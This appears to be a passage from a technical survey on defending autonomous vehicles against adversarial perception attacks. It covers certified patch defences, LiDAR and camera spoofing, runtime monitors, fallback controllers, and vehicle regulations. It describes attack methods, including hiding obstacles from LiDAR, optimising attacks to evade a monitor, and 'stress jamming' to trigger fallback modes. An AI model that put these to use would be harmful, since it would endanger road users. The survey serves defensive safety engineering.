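*PatchCleanser* (2021) introduced a method that hides parts of the image behind masks and works with any classifier. The developer first chooses a set of masks such that, wherever a patch of the stated size may be, at least one mask covers it completely. For a square patch of 32 pixels in an image of 224 by 224, 36 overlapping masks of 64 by 64 pixels are enough. The software then proceeds as follows:

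1. It classifies the image once with each mask. If all the labels agree, it returns that label.
2. If they disagree, it looks at each mask whose label differs from the majority's. It adds every mask in the set as a second mask, one after the other. If the label never changes, it returns that label.
3. If no label passes this test, it returns the majority label.

An image has a certificate if the classifier labels the unaltered version correctly under every pair of masks. This is enough because one of the masks covers the attacker's patch, and under that mask the attacked image is identical to the unaltered one. The classifier then labels it correctly whichever second mask the software adds, so the correct label passes the test in step 2 even if most other masks give a wrong label. A wrong minority label fails the test because one of the second masks covers the patch and restores the correct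 label.

The certificate therefore depends on how well the classifier recognises images with two pieces missing. In the example, the two masks can hide 16% of the picture. *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023) concludes that the way to raise certified accuracy is to train the classifier to stay accurate on such images.

*CertMask* (2025) reports a robust accuracy of 75.5% for a vision transformer against 32-pixel patches, which cover about 2% of the image and are the standard size in this research. The best earlier method of its kind reached 64.9%. Ordinary accuracy was 84.5%, so the defence reduces accuracy much less than the certificates based on distance do. Larger masks lower robust accuracy. With a different network, it fell from 68.5% to 54.3% when the masks grew from 56 to 120 pixels.

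Detecting a patch is easier than recovering the correct label despite it. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) describes a method that guarantees an alarm for every harmful patch of the stated size. On ImageNet with 2% patches, the method's certified accuracy was 70.1% for a vision transformer and 73.6% for another type of network. The earlier methods in the comparison reached at most 64.9% and 57.8%, respectively. An alarm is useful to a car only if the car can respond safely without knowing what the sign says.

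On a stop sign 75 centimetres wide that fills the image, a 2% patch is a sticker about 11 centimetres wide. The certificate does not apply to two such stickers on opposite sides of the sign, because no single mask covers both. It also does not apply to a pattern of infrared squares across the whole sign, like the one Zimmer and colleagues projected. Masks can also hide a digit on a speed-limit sign.

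### Objects, moving cameras and point clouds

A car's perception system must detect which objects are present and where they are, which is harder to certify than a single label. The 2026 competition included a simplified version of the YOLO object detector for images of 52 by 52 pixels. A tool had to prove that, after any small change to the pixels, at least one box would still show the same object with enough confidence. Such a proof rules out a removal attack of that size but not an injection attack, because the network could still add boxes for objects that don't exist.

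The competition also included a traffic-sign test with changes of 1 to 15 grey levels. It used only three images for each of three networks, so even proving every case would be weak evidence about signs in general.

Another test, the MetaRoom benchmark, covers geometric changes. A slight camera movement can change many pixel values at once, so a physically tiny change may be large in any norm. In the benchmark, a camera looking at indoor objects shifts or turns a little. The permitted movements include shifts of a hundredth of a millimetre and turns of 0.00025 degrees. The three best tools solved 99 of the 100 problems, with 93 proofs and 6 counterexamples. But a car at 54 km/h travels a hundredth of a millimetre in less than a microsecond, so these proofs cover hardly any real movement.

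The benchmark converts the movement into a separate range of values for each pixel. These ranges include every image the moving camera could record, but also many that it couldn't, because in reality the pixels change together. The proofs therefore hold for real movements, but a counterexample may be an image that no movement produces.

LiDAR attacks need another kind of set, because norms compare inputs with the same number of values, while an attacker with a laser adds or removes points. A realistic set would allow any number of changes within a range of angles, as masks do for patches. Sato and colleagues injected more than 6,000 points across 80 degrees, which indicates how large the set would have to be. If an attacker can delete every point from a pedestrian and leave a scene that looks like an empty road, no certificate for the LiDAR alone can be right both when the pedestrian is there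 and when the road is empty.

Hu and colleagues cite *COMMIT* (Huang, Chu and colleagues, 2025), which extends certificates to systems that combine several sensors. It addresses semantic attacks, which change the scene meaningfully rather than pixel by pixel.

### Errors in the proof software

The theorems assume exact arithmetic, but computers round, and verification tools contain bugs like other software. In the 2026 competition, eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The winner had one such failure, in a set of problems with deliberately hidden counterexamples. One unfinished tool accounted for 955 of the 1,135 failures, so the total overstates the problem for the better tools.

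Rounding can make the correct answer unclear. In earlier verification competitions, the organisers accepted counterexamples that violated the permitted limits very slightly. One tool could then prove a property while another refuted it, and both counted as right. Since 2026, counterexamples have to meet the limits exactly.

An error in a Lipschitz constant is especially dangerous because it can enlarge every certificate. A common way to calculate the constant approaches the true value from below. If the software stops too early and uses 0.5 instead of 1, every radius is twice as large as it should be. Brau and colleagues report that Tobler and colleagues found exploitable flaws of this general kind in the published code for a well-known method. In one demonstration, the code certified 98.42% of a test set of handwritten digits at a radius of 1.58, although adversarial examples were common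 within that distance. Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement and checked it with a formal proof, showing that such errors can be avoided.

### Do certificates make a system secure?

In *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue that even valid certificates may give users a false sense of security. They make three main objections.

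A certificate shows that the output is stable, not that it is correct. Cullen and colleagues give the example of a classifier that returns the same label for every image. No attack can change its output, so every image has a certificate, but the classifier is useless. Brau and colleagues agree and add that no current method can certify correctness, because that would require knowing the true label.

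Certified accuracy partly answers this objection because it counts only images that the model labels correctly. If a developer measures 66% on a representative test set, a new image from the same source has about a 66% chance of having a correct label that no permitted change can alter. The car can't determine whether a particular image has such a label. If it misreads a dirty sign, the certificate only guarantees that slightly different images of the sign would produce the same mistake.

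The second objection is that an image can have a certificate even if an attacker has already altered it. Even with a linear classifier, if an image is at distance $m$ from the boundary and an attacker moves it $2m$ straight across, it ends up at distance $m$ on the other side, and the wrong label has the same certified radius the correct label had.

However, a certificate can still rule out a successful attack of limited size. If the attacker can move an image by at most $\varepsilon$, and the image that arrives has a certified radius of at least $\varepsilon$, the original lies within that radius and has the same label, so the attack has failed. Cullen and colleagues accept this. In the example, software designed for changes of up to $2m$ would reject the altered image because its radius is only $m$, but it would also reject the original, which has the same radius.

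If software followed this rule and accepted only images with a certified radius of at least 1, the best network from Hu and colleagues would give a correct and accepted label for just 22.4% of ImageNet. Cullen and colleagues consider the absence of a certificate the only reliable information that a certificate method currently provides. That claim is too strong if the developer knows the limit $\varepsilon$, but it is a fair warning if $\varepsilon$ is only a guess. *MRCert* (2026) addresses the same problem for patches by certifying images that may already contain a patch when the deployed system receives them.

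The third objection is that certificates may help attackers. An attacker who knows that an image has a certified radius of 0.3 can skip any smaller changes. The attacker can also compare the radii of similar images to find which changes bring the image closer to the decision boundary. With only the label, the attacker couldn't tell this until the label changed.

Cullen and colleagues therefore recommend showing certificates only to trusted users, and a car has no reason to display its certified radii to anyone on the road. Withholding them makes sense when the attacker has no other access to the model. But an attacker who knows the network can calculate the radii, and one who can see the model's scores gets much the same information. Zimmer and colleagues' black-box attack on traffic signs, for example, needed only the scores. A certificate doesn't move the decision boundary closer to the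 input, so at worst it makes an existing weakness easier to find.

Cullen and colleagues worry more broadly that a company that hears the word "guarantee" may neglect other protections. To the objection that partial protection is still better than none, they reply that it can do harm if users mistake it for complete protection. They offer no evidence that this has happened with certificates, but the phrase "certified robust" would mislead most car buyers if it came without the set of permitted changes.

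### From the certified set to the road

A safety argument needs one more step. If $A(x)$ contains everything an attacker could turn the sensor data $x$ into, the certificate protects the system only if

$$A(x) \subseteq S(x).$$

The certificate proves that the output is the same for every input in $S(x)$. It provides no information about $A(x)$, the set of inputs an attacker can produce, which depends on tools such as lasers, mirrors and printers and on the attacks they can devise.

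Cullen and colleagues show that a certificate for one norm can fail to rule out attacks that are much smaller when measured by another. For a typical colour image, an L2 radius of 1.16 rules out uniform shifts of up to 0.003 per value. An attacker who can shift every value by 0.01, which is still hard to see, may succeed.

The connection is easier to establish if the inputs have physical units. The competition's ACAS Xu benchmark consists of 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has five inputs that describe the state of the aircraft, and engineers can compare the range of each input with real flights. Three tools settled all 186 problems, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. The proofs assume that the inputs are correct, so if false navigation signals give the wrong position for an aircraft, the network gives advice for a situation that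 doesn't exist.

Some researchers try to give camera images a similar description. In a benchmark for aircraft that taxi by camera, a second network generates the image from the aircraft's distance to the centre line, its heading and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. A proof over a stated range of these four inputs covers every image the generator can produce from that range. Nine tools solved all 60 problems, and 59 of the answers were proofs. But the result applies to a real runway only if the generator can reproduce what the camera would record there, and it was not built to imitate an attacker's lamp or printed pattern.

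For patches, a developer can at least calculate when a given object leaves the certified set. Suppose a certificate covers patches up to 32 pixels wide and the camera has a focal length of 1,000 pixels. A sticker 30 centimetres wide appears 32 pixels wide at a distance of

$$\frac{1{,}000 \times 0.3}{32} \approx 9.4 \text{ metres}.$$

The certificate covers the sticker from farther away, but not over the last 9.4 metres, which the car drives in about 1.1 seconds at 30 km/h. The developer could argue that the car will have read the sign before this stretch, or that people would notice and remove a larger sticker. Both claims are about roads and people, and they need separate evidence.

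Staged attacks can provide some of that evidence. A test team can put up stickers, lamps and mirrors, record the sensor output and check whether the changes fall within the certified set. A single recording outside the set shows that it is too small. For example, a sticker that also casts a shadow across the rest of the sign changes pixels that the patch certificate assumes are untouched. Recordings inside the set make it more plausible that the set is large enough, but no number of them can prove it.

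## Can the rest of the system limit the harm when perception is deceived?

A car that travels at 30 m/s (108 km/h), takes half a second to react and brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs 90 metres to stop: 15 before the brakes engage and 75 while braking. If its sensors can detect an obstacle 150 metres away, it has 60 metres to spare, which it covers in two seconds. An attacker can therefore hide a stationary obstacle for up to two seconds after it comes into range without causing a collision. For a detection range $R$, speed $v$, reaction time $t_r$ and braking deceleration $a$, this time margin is

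$$T = \frac{R}{v} - t_r - \frac{v}{2a}.$$

Like the classical margins, it has a physical unit, and it holds for lasers, mirrors and stickers alike. It shrinks quickly at higher speeds or on slippery roads:

| Speed | Detection range | Braking | Stopping distance | Time margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m/s | 150 m | 6 m/s² | 43 m | 5.3 s |
| 30 m/s | 150 m | 6 m/s² | 90 m | 2.0 s |
| 30 m/s | 120 m | 6 m/s² | 90 m | 1.0 s |
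| 30 m/s | 150 m | 3 m/s² (snow) | 165 m | none |
| 40 m/s | 150 m | 6 m/s² | 153 m | none |

If an attack outlasts the margin, the harm grows quickly. In the two-second case, hiding the obstacle for three seconds leads to an impact at 68 km/h, and hiding it for four raises the impact speed to 97 km/h.

The margin protects the car only if something limits how long the attack lasts. Sato and colleagues' laser hid a pedestrian from a car travelling at 60 km/h almost continuously between 70 and 20 metres, a distance the car covers in three seconds. With a range of 70 metres and the same reaction time and braking, the margin at that speed is only 2.3 seconds. Tape on a LiDAR or a scratch on a lens has no time limit. The formula also assumes the software recognises the obstacle as soon as the attack ends and then keeps braking. If the software loses the obstacle again and the car releases its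 brakes, the two-second margin no longer applies.

A drone that can hover has a similar margin, but an aeroplane can't stop in the air and needs a different safe response.

### How many false sensors can a system tolerate?

If some sensors still give correct readings, the system may be able to work out the truth while the attack continues. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, proved when this is possible for linear systems, which follow the equations

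$$x_{t+1} = A x_t, \qquad y_t = C x_t + e_t.$$

Here $x_t$ is the system's state, such as position and speed, $y_t$ is the list of sensor readings, and $e_t$ is what the attacker adds to them. The matrix $A$ describes how the state changes, and $C$ describes what the sensors measure. The attacker can add any amount to the readings of up to $q$ sensors but can't change the others. A norm-based certificate instead assumes that the attacker can change every input, but only by a small amount.

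Suppose three sensors measure the distance to the car ahead and report 50, 50 and 20 metres. If at most one reading is false, the distance must be 50 metres, because a distance of 20 would mean that two readings were false. With only two sensors, reporting 50 and 20, either reading could be false, so the system can detect that something is wrong but cannot determine the distance.

To tolerate $q$ false sensors, a system needs any two different states to produce different readings, over time, in more than $2q$ sensors. If two states differ in only $2q$, an attacker can falsify half of those, and the readings will fit both states equally well. The condition is equivalent to requiring that the sensors left after removing any $2q$ still determine the state. The number of false sensors must therefore be less than half the total, so three or four sensors can tolerate at most one, and five can tolerate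 at most two. Fawzi and colleagues proved that almost all linear systems reach this maximum.

The exceptions can matter in practice, for example in a car with two position sensors and one speed sensor. Only the position sensors can distinguish two states that differ only in position, because the speed reading is the same in both. If an attacker shifts one position reading by a constant 10 metres, the system can't determine which position is right. But if the false position also drifts, it implies a speed that contradicts the other two sensors, so the system can identify the false reading.

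The software can try to recover the state by looking for the smallest set of false sensors that would explain the readings. This search is practical for ten sensors, which have only 1,024 possible subsets, but not for large systems. A faster method chooses the state with the smallest sum of absolute deviations from the readings. For equivalent sensors, this is the median reading.

The faster method can fail where the full search succeeds. Suppose the true distance is 50 metres and the third sensor reports three times the distance. The correct readings are 50, 50 and 150, but an attacker changes the last one to 60. A distance of 50 metres then gives a total deviation of 90, while 20 metres gives $30 + 30 + 0 = 60$. The faster method picks 20 metres because its total deviation is smaller, although this would require two false sensors instead of one. Rescaling the third sensor solves the problem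 here, but larger systems may have no such simple fix.

The basic theorem also assumes exact measurements, but *Secure State Estimation* (2015) extends the approach to noisy ones. With three equivalent sensors, if each correct sensor is within 1 metre of the true distance, the median of all three is too, because a single false reading can't push the median outside the range of the other two. The error is therefore limited to 1 metre, which is bounded vulnerability in the strict sense.

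Learned perception strains these assumptions in several ways:

- No known matrix $C$ predicts the image that a pedestrian will produce.
- A detector can miss a pedestrian without any attack, so even an untouched camera may give a false result.
- The theorem limits the number of false sensors, but a single deformed cone can deceive a camera and a LiDAR together. Three cameras that run the same network may all fail because of one printed pattern.

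The method is therefore a better fit for position, speed and inertial sensors, which drones and aircraft also use, than for object detection.

*Detecting and Identifying Optical Signal Attacks on Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021) applies a related idea to cameras and LiDAR. It describes a system with one LiDAR and $n$ cameras that can identify up to $n-2$ attacked sensors. With six cameras, that is four of seven sensors, more than the three the theorem allows. Both results can hold only if the newer method assumes more about the attack. For example, three correct sensors that agree can stand out among four false ones, as long as the four don't all show the same false scene.

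### Testing the signal and the scene

A sensor that emits its own signal can check for spoofed signals by occasionally not emitting. Suppose a LiDAR omits 1% of its pulses at random. No return should arrive after an omitted pulse, but an attacker who sends pulses continuously will cause returns after some of them. If the attack affects 1,000 directions, the chance that the LiDAR fires in all of them is $0.99^{1000}$, or about 1 in 23,000. Sunlight or another car's LiDAR can occasionally cause such a return too, so the software should wait for several before it raises an alarm.

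An attacker can pass this test reliably only by waiting for each pulse before answering it, so the false point can't appear closer than the attacker's device, as with a relayed pulse. If the attacker doesn't wait, randomised pulse timing scatters the false points, and a return that arrives when the sensor has omitted a pulse shows that someone is sending false signals. An attacker who waits can still hide an object by replacing its genuine echo with a later one. The test also doesn't detect mirrors, which reflect the sensor's own pulses, and it can't be used with cameras, which don't emit pulses.

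Other checks test whether the scene is physically plausible. In a LiDAR scan, for example, the number of points on an object should match its distance. If a LiDAR measures every 0.2 degrees, neighbouring points are 3.5 centimetres apart at 10 metres and 14 centimetres apart at 40 metres, so a car 1.8 metres wide has about 52 points per scan line at the shorter distance and 13 at the longer one. Xiao, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Exorcising "Wraith"*, found that the fake cars in earlier attacks violated this relation and that their parts looked different from those of real cars. They built a module that examines these local details and can be added to existing detectors.

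The density check works well against Cao and colleagues' early attack, which used far fewer points than a real obstacle has. It should work less well against the complete fake cars that Sato and colleagues could produce. A phantom created by a mirror has the right density because the light actually travels the distance that the LiDAR measures.

Software can also check whether objects behave consistently over time. An object classified as a pedestrian but moving at 50 km/h is probably a misclassified vehicle. PhySense, a monitor by Yu, Li and colleagues, uses physical consistency to find and correct wrong detections. On three datasets, it detected attacks with more than 99% accuracy and corrected the results with an average accuracy of 98%. The team also tested it for 8.6 hours in a Tesla Model 3, with similar results. Although long for this field, the test was short for estimating how often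 rare false alarms occur. Even with no false alarms, it would only show, with 95% confidence, that they occur less than once every 2.9 hours on average.

If the system checks that its data are consistent over time, an attacker has to plan a whole sequence of false data. Hallyburton and colleagues did this by moving their false points gradually, and the tracker accepted them.

### Filters that remove false points

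Attackers can hide a parked car from a LiDAR detector by placing cardboard near it or a specially shaped object on its roof. The car's own points stay in the data, but the additional points make the network miss it. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Real-Time Defense against Object-Based LiDAR Attacks in Autonomous Driving*, built a filter that removes the additional points in three steps:

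1. The software groups the points in front of the car into clusters. If the most vehicle-like cluster has no matching detection, it counts as suspicious.
2. A neural network estimates the surface of the vehicle that may be hidden in the cluster.
3. The software deletes all points that are too far from this surface and gives the cleaned data to the detector.

The following rates show how often the detector then found the hidden vehicle, counting only frames in which the attack had succeeded without the filter:

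| Test | Hidden vehicle found |
|---|---|
| Recorded street data, four attacks, 10–50 metres | 88.3–95.0% |
| Attacks that were not in the training data | 86.7–91.7% |
| Training with random clusters instead of real attacks | 71.6–90.0% |
| Objects between the two vehicles | 86.7% |
| Real parked saloon car, three places | 86.7–93.3% |
| Real parked van | 80.0% |

Most of these rates come from 30 or 60 frames each, so differences of a few percentage points mean little. The filter clearly also works on attacks it was not trained for, though less reliably when the training data contain no real attacks.

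Its main advance is speed. On a workstation, the filter and the detector together took less than 0.06 seconds per frame. An earlier filter by some of the same researchers took 2.1 to 3.2 seconds, which would use up the two-second margin of the car at 30 m/s. A method that looks for the shadows objects cast in LiDAR data found 83.3% of the hidden vehicles but took more than 17 seconds. On a compact computer like one a car might carry, the new filter took 0.09 or 0.12 seconds, depending on the detector. A LiDAR that records ten frames per second leaves 0.1 seconds for each, so the slower combination would have to skip some frames.

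The filter works only if the hidden car's points are still in the data. If an attacker removes them with a laser, the first step finds no suspicious cluster, and the filter never starts.

Cameras need different filters. *Blinded by the Beam* (Solanki, Amiri and colleagues, 2026) examines laser attacks that add bright streaks or green circles to a camera image, using fixed patterns that an attacker doesn't have to adjust continuously. Its detector combines statistical and geometric features to catch both obvious and subtle patterns, and it reached over 90% accuracy in real time on a compact computer. A summary from Vanderbilt University doesn't include the false-alarm rate, which can't be calculated from accuracy alone. In a test with equal numbers of clean and attacked images, a detector with 90% accuracy could still raise a false alarm on 10% of the clean ones, which would mean three false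 alarms per second for a camera producing 30 clean images per second.

Processing time is also limited for cameras. *Laser Guard*, a similar detector, takes about 24 milliseconds to find laser spots and 57 to find beams, which is too slow to check every image from a camera that takes 30 per second.

### Attackers who know about the monitor

A runtime monitor, which checks inputs or outputs during operation, gives the attacker a second target. An attacker who knows how it works can include it in the search for an effective attack:

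$$\min_{x' \in X}\ L_{\text{perception}}(x') + \lambda\, L_{\text{monitor}}(x').$$

The attacker's search minimizes a weighted sum of two terms. The first is small when the perception software makes the error the attacker wants, and the second is small when the monitor raises no alarm. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the search prioritizes avoiding the alarm. A monitor that catches 90% of existing attacks may therefore catch far fewer attacks designed to evade it.

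Zhang and colleagues varied the type and position of the attacking objects, but they did not let an attacker optimise the objects against the filter. Solanki and colleagues used fixed patterns, so they did not test adaptation either. *Dynamic Defense for Car-Borne LiDAR Vehicle Detection* (2025) criticises existing defences for often targeting specific attacks and neglecting adaptive attackers. Experience with image classifiers suggests that this omission matters. Dreossi, Jha and Seshia (2018), in *Semantic Adversarial Deep Learning*, cite a study in which Carlini and Wagner broke ten recent defences.

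One response is to vary the networks an attacker has to fool. *Dynamic Defense* proposes a network that generates a group of new detectors whenever the car needs them, so an attacker can't study the ones in use. Anderson and Shumailov's *Situational Awareness and Adversarial Machine Learning* describes a related method called the Taboo Trap, in which the developer trains each copy of a network to avoid a different set of internal values. If a copy produces one of the values it was trained to avoid, the input is probably unlike anything in the training data, and the software can raise an alarm.

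Both methods make it harder to reuse an attack developed for a single network. But an attacker who can generate similar networks could optimise a pattern over many of them, much as expectation over transformation optimises a pattern over many viewing angles.

The time margin, the limit on false sensors and the distance limit from omitted pulses are bounds that hold against any attacker who satisfies their assumptions. Plausibility checks, filters and changing networks have only a measured success rate, which a new attack can lower.

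### What should the car do after an alarm?

Anderson and Shumailov argue that detecting an attack and responding cautiously is much easier than making a network robust. A common design for this has two controllers. A complex one drives normally, and a simpler one, which engineers have proved safe under stated conditions, takes over when a monitor raises an alarm. For a controller that only brakes, the condition is

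$$v\,t_r + \frac{v^2}{2a} \le D,$$

where $D$ is the distance ahead that is certainly clear. The monitor has to trigger the switch while this is still true.

The proof guarantees nothing if $D$ comes from the deceived detector. The simple controller therefore needs a separate source for $D$, such as a radar whose data do not pass through the same neural network, and the attacker must be unable to deceive that source as well. If $D$ is trustworthy, the design's bound holds whatever errors the network makes.

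Anderson and Shumailov say that some countries already require an autonomous vehicle to have a safety kernel that slows it down and stops it in its lane when the software is confused. They add that even stopping in lane is difficult, because vehicles often lose track of their lane at roadworks.

Stopping also has risks. Suppose a car at 30 m/s brakes at 6 m/s² because of a false alarm. Another car follows 30 metres behind, and its driver brakes equally hard after 1.5 seconds. The second car hits the first after about 4 seconds, at a relative speed of 32 km/h. If the first car brakes at only 2 m/s², the second driver can easily avoid a collision. But the first car then needs 240 metres to stop, including its reaction time, which is too far if a real obstacle is 150 metres away.

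The car often doesn't have to stop. If the monitor treats only the first 50 metres of the view as reliable, slowing to 78 km/h satisfies the condition.

The false alarm rate depends on how the software combines frames. In a simulation by Zhang and colleagues, a car approached roadside objects from 35 metres away at 25 km/h. Their filter made the detector report a non-existent vehicle in 1.3% of the frames with a billboard and 2.1% of those with a bus shelter. Each approach takes five seconds, or 50 frames at ten per second, so if the frames were independent, the detector would report at least one false vehicle in 48% of approaches to a billboard.

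Suppose that someone hides a real car in one of every million such approaches, and that the filter always reveals it at some point. If one frame is enough to trigger braking, there are about 480,000 false alarms for each real one. If the software waits for three frames in a row, there are about 100. Under either rule, an alarm is almost certainly false, but if one in 1,000 unnecessary stops causes a rear-end collision, the first rule causes 480 collisions for each attack it stops, and the second causes 0.1. Consecutive frames resemble each other, so the second rule would cause more false alarms than calculated here.

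An attacker can deliberately raise the false-alarm rate. In what Anderson and Shumailov call stress jamming, someone fills an area with adversarial examples so that many vehicles switch to their cautious fallback mode at once. If each vehicle stops, the attacker can block city traffic without hiding any obstacles. Developers must therefore also limit the harm the fallback can cause, and should assume that an attacker can trigger it at any time.

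A cautious mode that isn't disruptive may still be too slow to use all the time. *ARES* describes an object detector that normally runs in a fast, less secure mode because certifiably robust detection is too slow for constant use. In such a design, the certificate helps only while the secure mode is running, so an attacker will try not to trigger that mode.

### Searching for the errors that matter

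Many perception errors are harmless. If a network misses a car 300 metres away for one frame, nothing happens, and a vehicle that has already recorded a stop sign can still stop for it if the network misses it later. Dreossi and colleagues argue that developers should concentrate on errors that make the whole system violate a safety requirement.

Their example is an automatic emergency brake that has to keep the car at least 2 metres from any obstacle. For a drive of length $T$, the requirement is

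$$\lVert x_{\text{car}}(t) - x_{\text{obstacle}}(t) \rVert_2 \ge 2 \quad \text{for all } 0 \le t \le T.$$

Testing every possible image is out of the question, since a colour image of 1,000 by 600 pixels has 1.8 million values with 256 levels each. Their method, called compositional falsification, narrows the search:

1. It analyses the system with a classifier that is always right, and again with one that is always wrong. The situations that are safe in the first case but not in the second form the region of uncertainty, where the classifier's answer matters.
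2. It searches this region for images that the real classifier gets wrong. Instead of changing individual pixels, it moves the other vehicle or changes the brightness.
3. It checks whether each error leads to a violation in the complete system. If not, it updates the region and searches again.

At 30 m/s, the car can keep the required distance from a stationary obstacle if its classifier is perfect and the obstacle comes into view at least 92 metres ahead. If the classifier never recognises the obstacle, the car always gets too close. The region of uncertainty therefore contains obstacles in the lane that come into view at least that far away. Closer obstacles cause a violation even with perfect perception, so improving the network wouldn't help. The car would have to drive more slowly or brake harder.

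Dreossi and colleagues applied the method to two image classifiers, AlexNet and Inception-v3, in a simulated braking system. One image that Inception-v3 misclassified showed a vehicle too far away to be dangerous. Another showed a vehicle slightly on the wrong side of the road and close enough that the error could violate the requirement. An ordinary accuracy test would count the two errors equally.

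An attacker who can choose when errors occur may, however, cause more harm than a classifier that is always wrong. For example, the attacker could make the car brake for no reason just as a lorry comes up close behind, whereas an always-wrong classifier might have stopped the car long before the lorry arrived. This collision would also fall outside a requirement that covers only the distance to obstacles ahead.

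Falsification can prove that a system is unsafe by finding a single violation. If it finds none, the system may still be unsafe, unless analysis of the complete system also proves that no violation exists. Such a proof would cover only the changes that the model includes, such as changes in the other vehicle's position or the brightness. An attacker with a laser or a printed pattern can make changes that the model leaves out.

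## What evidence do standards and regulators ask for?

Suppose a car drives through a junction because its software missed the stop sign. If a memory chip failed, the case falls under ISO 26262, the road-vehicle standard for malfunctions. If every part worked but low sun or a stray sticker caused the error, it falls under ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise without a malfunction. If someone designed the sticker to hide the sign, it is a cybersecurity matter, for which the industry uses ISO/SAE 21434 and many countries apply UN Regulation No. 155 (R155). The developer needs different evidence for the last two cases, even though the camera may record nearly the same picture in both.

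### Standards for road vehicles

Two more documents cut across this division. ISO/PAS 8800 deals with AI components, and UL 4600 describes the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The wording of each document's scope decides whether it covers an attack on perception:

| Document | Edition | Wording that decides | Spoofed sensor | Printed pattern on a sign |
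|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | 2018 | Hazards from malfunctioning electronics | No | No |
| ISO 21448 | 2022 | Excludes cybersecurity threats | No | Only if nobody intended it |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | 2021 | Cybersecurity risks to electronic systems and their interfaces | Yes | Unclear |
| R155 | 2025 text | Cyber threats to electronic components | Yes | Unclear |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | 2024 | Unsafe behaviour due to insufficient outputs of AI components | The error, whatever its cause | The error, whatever its cause |
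| UL 4600 | 2023 | Everything relevant to the safety of an autonomous product | Yes, with the details left to security standards | Yes, with the same limit |

For the most critical functions, ISO 26262 gives a target of less than one dangerous random hardware failure in 100 million hours of operation. This target does not cover deliberate attacks, such as a roadside laser aimed at a car's sensors, so a car can meet it and still be easy to deceive.

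ISO 21448 asks the developer to search for conditions that trigger errors, such as glare or worn paint, and to show that the remaining risk is acceptable. Stray stickers are one such condition, and they can cause many errors. In *Adversarial Attacks against the Perception System of Autonomous Vehicles*, a master's thesis supported by the Dutch vehicle authority RDW, Gao digitally placed two patches at random positions on traffic signs in 600 images, and a standard detector got 147 of 732 detections (20%) wrong. When Gao computed changes to deceive the same detector, using only its outputs, the error rate reached 61% after ten rounds. The two tests used different images, so the rates are only roughly comparable, but testing with random changes again understates the error rate under attack.

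ISO/PAS 8800 is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue before a topic is ready for a full standard. It is useful here because it starts from the network's error, whether or not someone caused it deliberately. However, it doesn't specify how capable an attacker developers should assume. UL 4600 requires the safety case to address security, but it also leaves a gap because it sets no minimum level of robustness.

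### What Regulation 155 requires

The five standards are voluntary unless a law or contract refers to them, but R155 is binding where countries apply it. It has covered all new vehicles in the EU since July 2024 and new vehicle types in Great Britain since June 2026, according to *UN R155 compliance*, a guide from the car-security company VicOne.

A manufacturer first needs a security management certificate, valid for at most three years, and then an approval for each vehicle type. To get this approval, it must carry out an "exhaustive" risk assessment, protect the vehicle against the risks it finds and test whether the protection works. The authority checks the documents and tests a sample of the measures. After approval, the manufacturer must watch for new attacks and report at least once a year whether its defences are still effective.

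The UN Economic Commission for Europe's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) defines cybersecurity as protection from "cyber threats to electrical or electronic components". A laser that feeds false returns to a LiDAR counts as such a threat. A printed pattern on a stop sign touches no component of the car, so a manufacturer could argue that the regulation does not cover it. An authority could reply that the pattern attacks a function of the vehicle through its camera, and that the risk assessment must include "any other relevant risk" besides those listed.

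The list in Annex 5 shows what the drafters had in mind. Three entries come close to spoofed perception, but their prescribed defences fit it poorly:

| Threat in the annex | Prescribed defence | Difficulty with cameras and LiDAR |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofed messages, for example from satellites or other vehicles | Verify that messages are authentic and intact | Light from a road sign carries no proof of who made the sign |
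| Interference with short-range wireless systems or sensors | Security controls for systems with remote access | A lamp or laser needs no remote access |
| Manipulation of the information a sensor collects, for example with a magnet | Prevent and detect unauthorised access | A roadside attacker never touches the car |

Elsewhere, the annex suggests comparing data from different sources to counter manipulated sensor data. The suggestion concerns falsified driving data such as mileage, but sensor fusion applies the same idea. If a listed defence isn't sufficient, the manufacturer must find another appropriate one. But because the listed defences fit poorly, the regulation gives the manufacturer and the authority little help in deciding what would be enough.

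### The new rules for automated driving

On 24 June 2026, the UN forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems. There are two versions because countries approve cars in different ways. Countries can write Global Technical Regulation No. 26 into their own law, while UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that recognise one another's approvals. The UN sent No. 185 to those countries on 30 July, and it will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object within six months (United Nations, 2026).

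In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles. The road-safety agency NHTSA (2026) asked for public comments on the draft global text, partly to decide how the text could relate to future American rules.

Both versions require a safety case. The manufacturer must also have an audited safety management system, combine simulation with tests on tracks and public roads, and report on the cars once they are in service. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), the manufacturer must show that the system poses no unreasonable risk.

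*The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT, adds a comparison with a competent human driver, who would prevent "reasonably foreseeable and preventable" injuries. Taken literally, this is a demanding benchmark for spoofing. People can't see an infrared laser, so if one hid a pedestrian from the LiDAR, a competent driver would still see the pedestrian and brake. The manufacturer might argue that such an attack is not reasonably foreseeable, although researchers have published LiDAR attacks since 2015. According to AUTOCRYPT, the new rules stay consistent with R155 on cybersecurity, so the same uncertainty about printed patterns applies.

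The guidance on how to apply the rules was still a draft in the summer of 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, an entry on a website that tracks vehicle regulations, one proposal would change the security problems a manufacturer has to report from a compromised control unit to any identified threat to such a unit. The new wording would be better for addressing sensor attacks, since a laser can deceive a car without compromising any of its computers.

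### Aviation

Aviation rules separate security from other hazards more explicitly. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) requires large aeroplanes to be protected from "intentional unauthorised electronic interactions". Its guidance includes forged data in this category but excludes physical attacks and electromagnetic jamming. Under this wording, false satellite signals could qualify as forged data. A pattern painted beside a runway to mislead a landing camera would probably be excluded, because it looks more like a physical attack.

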